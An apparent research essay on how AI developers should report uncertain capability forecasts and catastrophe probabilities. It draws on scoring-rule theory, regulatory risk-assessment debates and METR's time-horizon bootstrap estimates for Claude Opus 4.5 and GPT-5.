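Ehm and colleagues also show how these yes-or-no decisions relate to pinball loss. Suppose a developer reports ten hours and the truth is thirteen. Anyone who acts on the report will make the wrong decision about a tier at eleven or twelve hours and the right decision about a tier at eight or fifteen. If possible tiers are spread evenly along the scale and each hour's worth of missed tiers costs c_u, the total cost is 3c_u, which equals the pinball loss. Similarly, an overstatement of three hours causes false alarms at three hours' worth of tiers and costs 3c_o.

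Pinball loss is therefore the total cost of threshold decisions when the thresholds are spread evenly along the scale of hours. Other choices of g correspond to other spreads. A logarithmic g gives each doubling equal weight, and a single tier puts all the weight at one point. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) uses this correspondence to split a score into ranges of thresholds, so that an evaluator can see how well forecasts do in each range.

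This gives straight-line costs a better justification than the idea that every hour of error does the same harm. A developer that publishes a capability figure often doesn't know which thresholds its readers care about, but it doesn't need to, as long as those readers agree on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

### How bad the outcomes beyond the quantile are

The 0.9 quantile doesn't depend on how far above it the top tenth of outcomes lie. This doesn't matter for a decision about a tier, because the model is either above the tier or not, but it matters to a reader who wants to know how bad a surprise could be. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, report the same criticism from finance, where banks use quantiles of their losses, called value at risk.

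The usual remedy in finance is expected shortfall, the average of the outcomes beyond the quantile. In the running example, expected shortfall at level 0.9 is the average of the top tenth of outcomes, 43.4 hours. If every horizon above the quantile of 27.9 hours exceeded it by twice as much, expected shortfall would rise to 58.9 hours. But expected shortfall is an average, so it depends on the scale. If the developer averaged in log hours and converted back, it would get 40.7 hours.

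No cost function leads a forecaster to report expected shortfall on its own. *Point predictions and elicitability* (Ziegel, 2025) calls a summary of a distribution elicitable if some cost function makes it the unique best report for every distribution under consideration. Means, quantiles and expectiles are elicitable under mild conditions. Gneiting proves that expected shortfall is not elicitable, and concludes that it is unclear how to compare forecasts of it.

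Suppose one developer is certain that its model's horizon is thirty hours, so its expected shortfall is thirty. A second developer gives its model a 95% chance of a ten-hour horizon and a 5% chance of a fifty-hour one. The top tenth of its distribution is half at fifty hours and half at ten, so its expected shortfall is also thirty. If a cost function made expected shortfall the best report, both developers would minimise their expected cost by reporting thirty.

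A third developer thinks the other two are equally likely to be right. Its expected cost for any report is the average of theirs, so 30 hours must be its best report too. But a quarter of its top tenth is at 50 hours and the rest is at 30, so its expected shortfall is 35 hours. Therefore, no cost function can make the expected shortfall the best report in all three cases.

Fissler and Ziegel found a way around this, which is to score expected shortfall and the quantile together. They give a whole family of suitable scores. One of them, rewritten here for a positive quantity whose high values are the dangerous ones, is

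(1/e) × (q + max(Y − q, 0) / (1 − τ)) + ln e

where q is the reported quantile at level τ and e is the reported expected shortfall. For any fixed e, the expected score is lowest when q is the true quantile, for the same reason as with pinball loss. The expected value of the part in brackets is then exactly the true expected shortfall. If that is s, what remains is s/e + ln e, which is lowest when e equals s. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting both numbers correctly.

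A developer could publish 27.9 hours as its 0.9 quantile and 43.4 hours as the average beyond it, and evaluators could later compare that pair with another forecaster's pair. They could not do this if the developer published only the 43.4 hours, because, as *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out, joint scoring requires estimates of both values.

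## Why a probability of harm is a different case

A time horizon can take many values, but a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Suppose a developer counts a catastrophe within the year as 1 and no catastrophe as 0, and gives the catastrophe a probability of 1%. Every quantile up to level 0.99 is then 0, and every quantile above that level is 1. The developer would report 0 if its cost ratio were 9, but 1 if the ratio were 999.

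Neither report is much use to a reader. The developer with a ratio of 9 would also report 0 if the probability were one in a billion. From the other developer's 1, a reader can learn only that the probability is above one in a thousand. Reporting 1 amounts to applying the threshold rule for risk tiers without giving the evidence. The mean of the outcome, by contrast, is the probability itself, 0.01.

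### Averaging over an uncertain probability

The developer may also be unsure what the probability is. Suppose its beliefs about the annual probability of a catastrophe are lognormal, with a median of 1 in 10,000 and a 0.95 quantile of 1 in 1,000. The developer might want to report a high quantile because understating a risk seems worse than overstating it.

To see why that doesn't follow, let p be the annual probability without extra safeguards and H the harm a catastrophe would do. A set of safeguards d costs K(d) a year and leaves a fraction r(d) of the probability in place. For a known p, the expected cost is

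K(d) + r(d) H p

If p is uncertain, the developer averages this over its beliefs and gets

K(d) + r(d) H E[p]

Only the mean of p, the probability of harm, affects which safeguards a developer should choose. Two developers with the same mean should therefore choose the same safeguards, even if one is far less certain about p.

The log standard deviation in the example is 1.4, which makes the mean about 2.7 in 10,000. The table shows what a developer would pay for a safeguard that halves the probability of a $10 billion catastrophe, depending on which figure it treats as the probability.

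| Figure used | Annual probability | Most it would pay per year |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 10,000 | $0.5 million |
| Mean | 2.7 in 10,000 | $1.3 million |
| 0.95 quantile | 10 in 10,000 | $5 million |

The safeguard prevents an expected loss of $1.3 million a year. A developer that used the median would turn it down at $1 million, and one that used the 0.95 quantile would buy it at $3 million. A developer that thinks $10 billion is too low a value for the lives at stake should raise that figure rather than the probability.

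The mean is still best when understating the probability does more damage than overstating it. Let V(p) be the lowest expected cost the developer can achieve if the probability is p. The extra cost of acting on a wrong figure a is then

V(a) + V′(a)(p − a) − V(p)

V is concave because it is the minimum of a set of straight lines, one for each choice of safeguards. The extra cost therefore belongs to Savage's family, with φ equal to −V, and reporting the mean minimises the expected value of every cost in that family.

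### The dispute over cancer and reactor risks

Regulators have argued about this choice for decades. In its 1986 policy on safety goals, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted mean estimates for comparing the risk of death from reactors with its numerical goals, though it still wanted analysts to examine the uncertainty. The same year, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued guidelines for estimating a "plausible upper bound" on cancer risk.

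Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986), in *The Perils of Prudence*, attacked the EPA's approach with an example about two chemicals. Chemical A gives a person a 1 in 10,000 risk of cancer for each year of exposure. Chemical B is probably harmless, but has a 5% chance of posing a risk of 1 in 1,000. The upper bound for B is ten times the risk from A, so a cautious assessor would choose A. But the chance of getting cancer from B is 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is half the chance from A. Because the person either gets cancer or doesn't, risk aversion gives them no reason to prefer A.

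Nichols and Zeckhauser accept that people reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a gamble. A homeowner might pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1 in 1,000 chance of fire, when the expected loss is $100. The homeowner pays the extra $100 because losing the house would be so bad, and doesn't need to overstate the chance of fire to justify it.

Upper bounds also distort comparisons, because they exaggerate the most uncertain risks most. If substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten, B will look two and a half times as dangerous as A. Nichols and Zeckhauser saw this problem in the debate over leaded petrol. Critics warned that removing lead could increase emissions of benzene, a carcinogen. The EPA extrapolated its benzene estimate from workers exposed to concentrations over 1,000 times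 higher than those in ordinary air, while its lead estimate included only harms documented at or near current levels.

Eight years later a committee of the US National Research Council could not agree on how cautious the EPA's default assumptions should be, and published two opposing appendices. Finkel (1994), in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, defended assumptions that are scientifically credible and tend to overestimate risk. Finkel argued that the public clearly minds deaths from underestimated risks more than money wasted on overestimated ones, perhaps because deaths are irreversible or because people anticipate regret.

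Finkel's analogy is a traveller who has to catch a plane and would rather be ten minutes early than ten minutes late. That traveller should plan around a high quantile of the journey time. But journey time is a quantity, like the time horizon, and how bad the outcome is depends on how many minutes early or late the traveller is. The harm from a catastrophe depends on whether it happens, and the probability only determines how heavily to weigh that harm. Once a decision-maker has included the harm and the price of safeguards in the calculation, adding a preference for overestimates counts the same harm twice, unless they care about regret for its own sake.

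Finkel has a better argument against people who call for a "best estimate" and then use a median or a mode. Those figures are usually below the mean when the uncertainty is skewed, so they understate expected harm. The committee's main report, the National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), gives the example of a risk estimated at 1 in 100,000 that could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. The average risk is then about 1 in 2,000, which is 50 times the estimate.

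In their reply, *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*, McClellan and North object that whoever picks the cautious assumptions ends up making policy. They grant that in theory the expected value is the best single number for a decision, but they would rather give decision-makers the whole distribution. If a substance has a high risk under one biological theory and no risk under another, they would report both theories and the probability of each. Finkel also rejects reporting only the average in this case, so the disagreement between the two appendices is less about reporting than about which assumptions to start from.

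The main report is even more cautious about averaging across theories. If one model predicts that a hurricane will hit New Orleans and another predicts Tampa, it would be foolish to send relief workers to Alabama because it is halfway between. But an expected-cost calculation would compare the expected losses from sending workers to each place, and the loss for Alabama would not be the lowest. Averaging probabilities of harm is safer than averaging locations because expected harm is proportional to the probability. The objection to averaging is stronger for communication, since a reader who sees only the average can't tell that a single experiment might eliminate most of the risk or multiply it.

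### How cautious assumptions compound

Assessors often estimate the probability of harm by multiplying several uncertain factors. An AI developer might multiply the chance that a capable group attempts an attack, the chance that its model gives the group decisive help, and the chance that the attack then succeeds. If the developer uses a high estimate for each factor to be safe, the product will be at a much more extreme percentile than any of the inputs.

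Suppose the three factors are independent, lognormal and equally uncertain, and their product has the distribution in the running example. The 0.95 quantile of each factor is 3.8 times its median. Multiplying the three quantiles gives 54 times the overall median, or 54 in 10,000. That is five times the true 0.95 quantile and twenty times the mean.

In logarithms, the three cautious steps add up to 3 × 1.645 standard deviations of a single factor. The standard deviation of the sum is only √3 times that of a single factor, because independent errors partly cancel. The result is 1.645 × √3, or 2.85, standard deviations above the median, which is the 0.998 quantile. With five factors it would be roughly the 0.9999 quantile. Bogen (1994) analyses this effect for products of lognormal factors in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*. Nichols and Zeckhauser similarly note that doubling the expected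 value of each of five independent factors multiplies the expected risk by 32.

A developer that wants the 0.95 quantile of the product has to combine the uncertainties before reading off the quantile. *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* does this for perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid. The 95th percentile is 1.89 times the median for one input and 4.3 times the median for another. Multiplying these ratios would give a combined ratio of 8.1, but adding the squares of their logarithms, taking the square root and exponentiating gives about 4.9.

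Means are simpler to combine, because the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means. But independence is a strong assumption for AI risks, because a model that turns out more capable than expected may both give more help and make the attack more likely to succeed. If the three factors always rose and fell together, multiplying their 0.95 quantiles would give exactly the 0.95 quantile of the product, but multiplying their means would understate the true mean by a factor of seven.

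In practice, the amount of caution that builds up varies. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* argues that the EPA's guidelines for toxic waste cleanup lead to far more protection than its own criteria for acceptable risk require. Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, examined five published simulations and some simpler cases, and found a dramatic effect in some and a modest one in others. The National Research Council describes a study of a coal-fired power plant in which the EPA's supposedly cautious figure was only at the 83rd percentile.

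Finkel points out an exception. If each factor is so uncertain that its mean is above its 0.95 quantile, the product of those quantiles falls further below the overall mean with each added factor, even as it reaches a higher quantile of the overall distribution.

### Reasons to use an upper quantile anyway

A rule may require a quantile. If a regulator demands that the annual probability of catastrophe be below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the developer has to show that the 0.95 quantile of that probability is below 1 in 1,000. The perchloroethylene calculation similarly finds the dose at which, with 95% confidence, no more than 1 person in 100 would be affected. Regulators may find such a rule attractive because it leaves a margin in case assessors are too optimistic. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends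 setting thresholds with margins of safety for uncertain estimates.

A confidence rule departs from expected-cost reasoning and can approve the more dangerous of two models. Suppose one model has a risk that everyone agrees is 1.1 in 1,000. Another has a 96% chance of posing no risk and a 4% chance of posing a risk of 1 in 10. The first model fails the rule and the second passes, even though the second has a higher mean risk, 4 in 1,000.

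Expected-cost reasoning can account for the caution that irreversible harm justifies. Part of the reason for caution belongs in H, since a loss that nobody can repair is a bigger loss. The rest comes from the value of waiting to learn more, which the earlier formula leaves out because it assumes a single decision. Suppose releasing a model would bring $20 million in benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $10 billion. The developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model poses a 1 in 100 risk of catastrophe, and otherwise it poses none. The mean risk is 1 in 1,000, so the expected harm is $10 million and releasing the model now has a net value of $10 million.

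But if a test costing $1 million would reveal which case is true, the developer could run it and release the model only if it is harmless. That plan is worth $17 million (90% of $20 million, minus the cost of the test). If the risk were known to be exactly 1 in 1,000, the test would be a waste of money. The mean is the same in both situations but the best decision differs, so the developer needs the distribution. The 0.95 quantile alone wouldn't help. It is 1 in 100, which would suggest that the model is too dangerous to release and wouldn't show that it is probably harmless.

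Developers may also make the same mistake about many models at once. Suppose a company runs 100 models for ten years each and holds the running example's beliefs about the annual risk from each. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.27 whether the models share one unknown probability or each has its own. If they share one, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 23% to 17%, but the chance of two or more rises from about 3% to about 5%.

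Whether the shared error matters depends on how harms add up. If a second catastrophe is as bad as the first, the mean is enough. If the second is worse, perhaps because the first used up the resources for recovery, the developer should count the extra harm and average over the whole distribution. This is still expected-cost reasoning. If the first catastrophe would make a second impossible, sharing the error lowers the expected harm.

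Nichols and Zeckhauser consider a similar argument about their two chemicals. At the rates they give, chemical A would cause about 100 cancers a year among a million people, while B would have a 5% chance of causing 1,000. (Their own totals are ten times lower, apparently by mistake, but the ratio is the same.) Someone who thinks the badness of a disaster rises with the square of the number of victims should prefer A, because B's expected badness is about five times greater. Nichols and Zeckhauser are very sceptical of that view, since it implies that preventing a million separate deaths is worth no more than preventing one accident that kills 1,000 people. They argue that even if the view were right, it would not justify inflating the estimate of risk.

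The clearest departure from expected-cost reasoning is ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown odds with the same average. One version is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost under the worst probability that seems plausible. If the developer treats anything up to its 0.95 quantile as plausible, it will act as though the risk were 1 in 1,000. The drawback is that the same attitude would lead someone to choose chemical A and double their chance of cancer.

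That drawback is easier to accept if nobody trusts the probabilities. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that analysts of advanced AI can't even list the catastrophes to which they should assign probabilities. They propose that some teams write detailed scenarios while insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. An analyst who expects to have missed some dangers should shift the whole distribution upward, including its mean. The omission alone doesn't justify choosing a higher quantile of the original distribution, and that quantile may still be too low.

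When uncertainty is very wide, an upper quantile may even be less cautious than the mean. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may span a very broad range of plausible values. Suppose the developer's median is 1 in a million and its 0.95 quantile is 1 in 1,000. If its beliefs are lognormal, with any value above 1 counted as 1, the mean is about 1.7 in 1,000, which is higher than the 0.95 quantile. About 98% of that mean comes from the top 5% of the distribution, where the developer has the least evidence and a different choice of curve could change the mean severalfold. A developer can therefore have more confidence in its 0.95 quantile than in its mean, even though expected harm depends on the mean.

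The National Research Council suggested that the EPA might report expected shortfall at level 0.95 (the average of the top 5%), which is always at least as high as both the mean and the 0.95 quantile. In the original example, with a median of 1 in 10,000, this would be about 2.1 in 1,000, eight times the mean. It would guard against understating the expected harm, but it depends even more on the part of the distribution the developer knows least about.

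## Whose costs set the level

A developer that wants to report a quantile of its model's time horizon first needs the ratio of the cost of overstating it to the cost of understating it. A mistake in a published capability figure harms several groups, and they would not agree on the ratio.

A developer that understates its model's capability may face lawsuits, a damaged reputation and a rush to add safeguards after release. If it overstates capability, it pays for safeguards the model didn't need and loses users. Suppose each hour of understatement does nine units of harm, eight of them to people outside the company, and each hour of overstatement does one unit, all to the company. A developer that counted only its own losses would have a cost ratio of 1 and publish the median, ten hours. If it counted everyone's, the ratio would be 9 and it would publish 27.9 hours.

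Understating a model's capability usually harms the public more than overstating it. People who have never used the model can be victims of an attack that it made possible. The public also loses out when overstatement leads to unnecessary safeguards that delay a useful product, but people can usually recover from a delay.

A regulator is supposed to count everybody's losses, which gives a ratio of 9 here. Its officials may favor a higher ratio, because voters are more likely to notice a disaster the regulator failed to prevent than a benefit that arrived late.

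Customers who rely on the model for work stand to lose more from overstatement than from understatement. If they give the model a project that is too long for it, they may have to pay for the failed attempt, for finding the errors and for redoing the work. If the published figure is too low, their staff keep doing work that the model could have done, which wastes wages but rarely causes other damage.

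These costs depend on the decision as well as on who makes it. A bank might want a low estimate of a model's capability when deciding which projects to delegate to it, and a high estimate when deciding how well to defend its network against criminals who use the same model.

### Two readers of one figure

Suppose a security team has a cost ratio of 9, and a customer loses four times as much from an hour of overstatement as from an hour of understatement. The customer's ratio is 0.25, so its level is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. In the ten-hour example, the security team needs the 0.9 quantile, which is 27.9 hours, and the customer needs the 0.2 quantile, which is 5.1 hours. These figures differ by a factor of more than five, even if the two readers agree about the model.

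The table shows the expected cost to each reader if both act on the same published figure. The smaller of each reader's two unit costs is set to 1.

| Published figure (hours) | Cost to security team | Cost to customer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 81.3 | 10.3 | 91.6 |
| 10 | 54.8 | 14.2 | 69.0 |
| 14.1 | 42.0 | 22.2 | 64.2 |
| 27.9 | 29.6 | 64.2 | 93.8 |
| Each reader's own quantile | 29.6 | 10.3 | 39.9 |

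A customer that plans around the security team's figure has an expected loss six times higher than necessary. The best single figure for both readers is the two-thirds quantile, 14.1 hours, because together they lose 10 units for each hour of understatement and 5 for each hour of overstatement, a ratio of 2. But this isn't the best figure for either reader alone, and their total expected loss is about 60% higher than if each used its own quantile.

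The compromise also depends on how the developer weighs one reader's losses against the other's. In the table, a unit of harm to the security team counts the same as a unit of harm to the customer. If the team's harm counted ten times as much, the best single figure would rise to 24.3 hours. The developer has to choose this weighting before publishing a compromise and can't derive it from forecasting theory.

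### Publishing the distribution

The developer could avoid the comparison by publishing the whole predictive distribution, or enough quantiles to describe it. In the example it might publish these five:

| Level | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 3.6 | 5.1 | 10 | 19.6 | 27.9 |

The customer would read off 5.1 hours and the security team 27.9. A reader with a risk tier at twenty hours could see that the chance of crossing it is a little under 20%. The developer wouldn't need to know anyone's costs, or even who its readers are.

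In *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2021) add that forecasts are easier to judge afterwards if they give a full distribution, because there are established methods for testing distributions and ranking rival forecasters.

There is less reason to report the full distribution when there is only one reader. *Testable Implications of Forecast Optimality* (Patton and Timmermann, 2005) cites a result by Machina and Granger that, under certain conditions, some single figure leads a decision-maker to the same choice as the full distribution. A developer may therefore lose nothing by giving its own safety team, whose costs it knows, one number.

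Developers can publish several quantiles even though a safety trigger uses only one. A policy can say that stronger safeguards apply when the 0.9 quantile is above twenty hours, and anyone applying it can look up that quantile in the published set. The usual objection, that only one number gets used anyway, is stronger for headlines. A journalist given five numbers will probably print only one, and a high figure such as "up to 28 hours" makes a better story than a middle one such as "probably about ten".

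Experiments with weather forecasts suggest that ordinary readers can use more than one number. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) asked participants to play a road maintenance manager who could pay to salt the roads or risk a penalty if they froze. Participants who saw uncertainty estimates with the temperature forecast made better decisions than those who saw only the temperature, and they trusted the forecast more. Advice on whether to salt didn't improve decisions by itself, but combining it with uncertainty estimates gave the best results.

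Publishing uncertainty doesn't seem to damage a forecaster's credibility much either. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, that found only a small loss of trust, mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of numbers. But in *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users and the Impact of Visualizations*, Savelli and Joslyn (2013) found that some people who saw a temperature range drawn as a graphic mistook its two ends for the daytime high and the night-time low. A reader could similarly mistake "3.6 to 27.9 hours" for the range of tasks the model can do.

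The experimenters also told the road-salting participants what each mistake would cost, whereas a customer choosing among five quantiles in a capability report has to work that out. The experiments therefore give more support to publishing several quantiles, with one recommended for a named purpose, than to publishing a curve with no recommendation.

### A value judgement inside a number

If a developer does put one cost-matched quantile in the headline, a statement like "Our next model will have a time horizon of 27.9 hours" sounds like a finding about the model, but it also contains a decision about how many needlessly blocked users are worth one missed danger. Nobody appointed the company's forecasters to make that decision. McClellan and North had a similar worry about the cautious assumptions in cancer risk estimates.

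The objection partly applies to the median too. A reader who acts on the median without adjusting it treats overstating and understating capability as equally bad, which is also a value judgement, and a strange one for a weapons capability. But failing to say which quantile is reported is a bigger problem than the choice of quantile. "We think there is a 10% chance that the horizon exceeds 27.9 hours" states what the developer believes, and someone with quite different values could accept it, even though the developer made a value judgement in choosing that quantile for the headline.

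So the remedy is to print the level and the cost ratio beside the figure, and to say whose costs the ratio includes. A developer might write: "27.9 hours (0.9 quantile). We treat an hour of understatement as nine times as costly as an hour of overstatement, counting harm to the public." When costs are proportional to the size of the error, the level already implies the ratio, but readers may take a level of 0.99 as a sign of scientific rigour and a ratio of 99 to 1 as a claim that needs defending.

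Leaving out the level and ratio causes mistakes whether readers adjust the figure up or down. Suppose the security team mistakes 27.9 hours for a median and knows roughly how uncertain such forecasts are. It will correct for its ratio of 9 by multiplying by 2.8 again and plan for 78 hours, which is above the 0.99 quantile of the developer's forecast. The customer, making the same assumption, will scale the figure down to its own 0.2 quantile and get 14.2 hours, nearly three times the figure it needs.

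Changing the ratio also distorts comparisons over time. If a developer raised its ratio from 1 to 9 between two reports, the reported capability would almost triple even though the forecast had not changed.

### Inferring the ratio from past forecasts

When a forecaster hasn't stated a ratio, an outsider can try to work it out from the record. Economists used to assume that errors in both directions were equally costly, usually with squared error, and then test whether forecasters were rational. Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, instead assume that the forecaster was rational and ask which costs would make the published forecasts the best available.

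If costs are proportional to the size of the error in each direction, the simplest version of the method only requires counting. Suppose a developer has published twenty forecasts and the outcome fell at or below the forecast in fifteen cases. The forecasts behaved like 0.75 quantiles, so the implied cost ratio is 0.75 / 0.25, or 3. If costs instead grow with the square of the error, with a different weight for each direction, the implied ratio is the total overstatement divided by the total understatement.

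Counting how often outcomes exceed forecasts always yields some cost ratio, so the count alone could be used to excuse any bias. Testing whether the forecasts were rational requires information the forecaster had at the time, such as its previous error. If a developer was deliberately publishing 0.75 quantiles, outcomes should exceed its forecasts a quarter of the time, whether its previous forecast was too low or too high. If they exceed its forecasts 50% of the time after an underestimate and 10% of the time after an overestimate, no single cost ratio fits both rates, and the developer was failing to learn from its mistakes.

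*Estimating Loss Function Parameters* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2002), an earlier version of the work, applied the method to forecasts of government budget deficits by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the OECD. In the IMF's current-year forecasts for Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, the deficit turned out smaller than predicted in 15 or 17 years out of 20. With straight-line costs, those counts imply that predicting too small a deficit was between three and six times as costly to the IMF as predicting too large a one. Elliott and colleagues rejected rationality 36 times across the countries and tests when they assumed equal costs, but only seven times when they let the cost ratio vary. Some of that drop is expected, because letting the ratio vary makes any record easier to fit.

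Less asymmetric costs seem to be enough to explain private forecasters' predictions. In *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) studied 108 professional forecasters of US output growth, 90 of whom had predicted too little growth on average. In most of the estimates, overprediction was between one and a little over two times as costly as underprediction. A separate survey hints that forecasts also reflect the costs of the forecaster's employer. Elliott and colleagues could reject the combination of rationality and equal costs for none of six academics, one of twelve industry economists and six of fifteen bank economists. These groups are very small, with as few as ten forecasts per person.

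The US Federal Reserve has a longer record. *Testing Forecast Optimality under Unknown Loss* (Patton and Timmermann, 2007) found that the Fed's forecasts of output growth were not optimal for any cost that depended only on the size and direction of the error. The forecasts could be optimal if predicting too much growth cost the Fed more than predicting too little, especially when growth was low. If so, the Fed's cost ratio changes with the state of the economy. An AI developer's cost ratio might similarly change as its models approach a risk tier, and a single ratio estimated from its whole record would not show that change.

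Schmidt and colleagues revisited the Fed's growth forecasts with 176 quarters of data and reached a different conclusion about which error the Fed minds more. The forecasts made late in each quarter behaved like a constant quantile at level 0.59, which implies that the Fed treated predicting too little growth as about 1.4 times as bad as predicting too much. For forecasts made nearer the middle of the quarter, the level rose with the growth the Fed expected. Their fitted equation gives a level of about 0.67 when the Fed predicts 5% growth and about 0.46 when it predicts none. In both analyses, the Fed appears more cautious about overprediction when growth looks weak, but the analyses disagree about which error it minds more in ordinary times.

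### Shading or plain error

Even 176 quarters of data give only a rough estimate of the ratio. The standard error on the Fed's level of 0.59 is 0.04, so the 95% range for the level is about 0.51 to 0.67, which corresponds to a ratio between roughly 1 and 2.

High quantiles are worse, because nearly all the information comes from the few outcomes above the published figure. Suppose a developer does publish 0.9 quantiles and has issued twenty of them. On average, two outcomes will be above the published figure, which gives the correct ratio of 9. If only one is, the estimate is 19, and if three are, it is 5.7. There is a 12% chance that none are, which makes the estimate infinite. Distinguishing a ratio of 9 from a ratio of 4 with reasonable confidence would take roughly a hundred forecasts. A developer that issued four a year would need 25 years, and its costs would have to stay the same throughout.

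A long record still wouldn't reveal the shape of the costs. Schmidt and colleagues give an example with normal distributions in which the same series of forecasts, however long, is both a 0.40 quantile and a 0.35 expectile. Assuming straight-line costs would imply that overprediction was 1.5 times as costly as underprediction, while assuming squared costs would imply 1.9 times.

The hardest thing to establish is whether the forecaster meant to err more often in one direction at all. Suppose a developer has a ratio of 9 and intends to publish the 0.9 quantile, but is overconfident and thinks the log standard deviation is 0.4 when its errors justify 0.8. It publishes 16.7 hours instead of 27.9, and over many such forecasts about 26% of outcomes exceed the published figure instead of 10%. An outsider would infer a ratio of 2.8, because a well-calibrated developer with that ratio would have the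 same record.

The test based on past information doesn't help here, because the overconfidence is constant and the exceedances follow no pattern. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* shows that the standard tests of rationality have the same weakness. Asymmetric costs can offset a real bias so closely that the tests almost never detect it, and strongly asymmetric costs can make a rational forecaster fail them up to 90% of the time.

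Schmidt and colleagues list explanations for the Fed's forecasts that don't involve costs. Its staff may overreact to news, or may underestimate how strongly government policy pulls growth back towards its usual rate. An AI developer whose forecasts were repeatedly too low might have feared overstating capability, or might have failed to anticipate how fast models would improve. Outsiders could not easily tell which from its record unless it had published the intended quantile level beforehand. If it had said that its figures were 0.9 quantiles, and 26% of outcomes exceeded them instead of about 10%, outsiders would know the forecasts were too low without having to guess at its costs.

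## Uncertainty about a model that already exists

A developer that wants to publish the 0.9 quantile of a model's time horizon needs a probability distribution for that horizon. For a finished model, the obvious source is the calculation behind the 95% interval that METR publishes with each time horizon. The upper end of that interval looks like a 0.975 quantile, and the same calculation would give any other quantile.

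### How METR calculates the interval

The curve that METR fits to a model's successes and failures is logistic, as METR (2026) explains in a note on its modelling assumptions. If a task takes a person t minutes, the model's chance of success is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most likely, separately for each model. The suite it used until autumn 2026 had about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of sixteen counts four times as much as a single task, instead of sixteen times.

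To see how much h depends on the particular tasks, METR uses a bootstrap, which refits the curve to random resamples of its data. It draws families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each chosen family and runs within each chosen task in the same way, recalculates the weights, and fits a new curve. After many repetitions, the interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

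Resampling only the runs would make the interval much too narrow. Nguyen and Fithian re-analyzed METR's data and found that when a model attempted the same task repeatedly, its attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Repeating a task therefore adds little information, and most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite. METR says the resulting intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction.

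Part of the reason is that the curves are flat. METR first put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 289 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27, which implies a β of about 0.58. On that curve, the model still has a 40% chance of success on a task twice as long as its 50% horizon. If its success rate near that horizon were five percentage points higher, the horizon would be about 40% longer. With a curve twice as steep, the same change would make the horizon about 19% longer.

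### Claude Opus 4.5 on two test suites

METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 with two suites. The first gave 289 minutes, with an interval from 110 to 1,268. The second, released in January 2026, gave 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The central estimate rose by 11% and the upper bound fell by 43%.

The table shows what a developer would have published at several quantile levels for this model and for GPT-5, which METR also measured on both suites. The 0.2 and 0.9 quantiles are approximations that assume the central estimate is the median and the distribution has a lognormal shape on each side of it.

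| Model and figure | First suite (minutes) | Second suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, 0.2 quantile | 191 | 244 | +28% |
| Opus 4.5, central estimate | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| Opus 4.5, 0.9 quantile | 760 | 548 | −28% |
| Opus 4.5, 0.975 quantile | 1,268 | 729 | −43% |
| GPT-5, 0.2 quantile | 102 | 165 | +62% |
| GPT-5, central estimate | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| GPT-5, 0.9 quantile | 220 | 363 | +65% |
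| GPT-5, 0.975 quantile | 281 | 480 | +71% |

A security team reading the 0.9 quantile for Opus 4.5 would have lowered its estimate of the model's capability, while a customer reading the 0.2 quantile would have raised theirs.

The upper bound fell because the first suite had only 14 tasks that take people eight hours or more, while the second has 31. When a suite has few long tasks, some resamples leave out most of the ones the model failed. With so few failures left, the curve declines slowly at the long end and crosses 50% at a task length far beyond any the model attempted. The lower bound is less affected because the suite has many shorter tasks.

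When METR published the first estimate, it said it did not think the high upper bound reflected the model's actual capabilities, because the suite had too few long tasks to rule out high values with confidence. It also said it would be surprised if further investigation showed a horizon above twenty hours. METR based this view on experience of using the model and on other benchmarks, which the bootstrap does not take into account. Surprise alone would still be consistent with the interval, since a 0.975 quantile should be exceeded only one time in forty.

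The resampling distribution describes how much the estimate would vary if METR had drawn different tasks of the same kind. A developer's belief should also take account of everything else the developer knows about the model, so a quantile of the resampling distribution is not necessarily a quantile of an informed belief.

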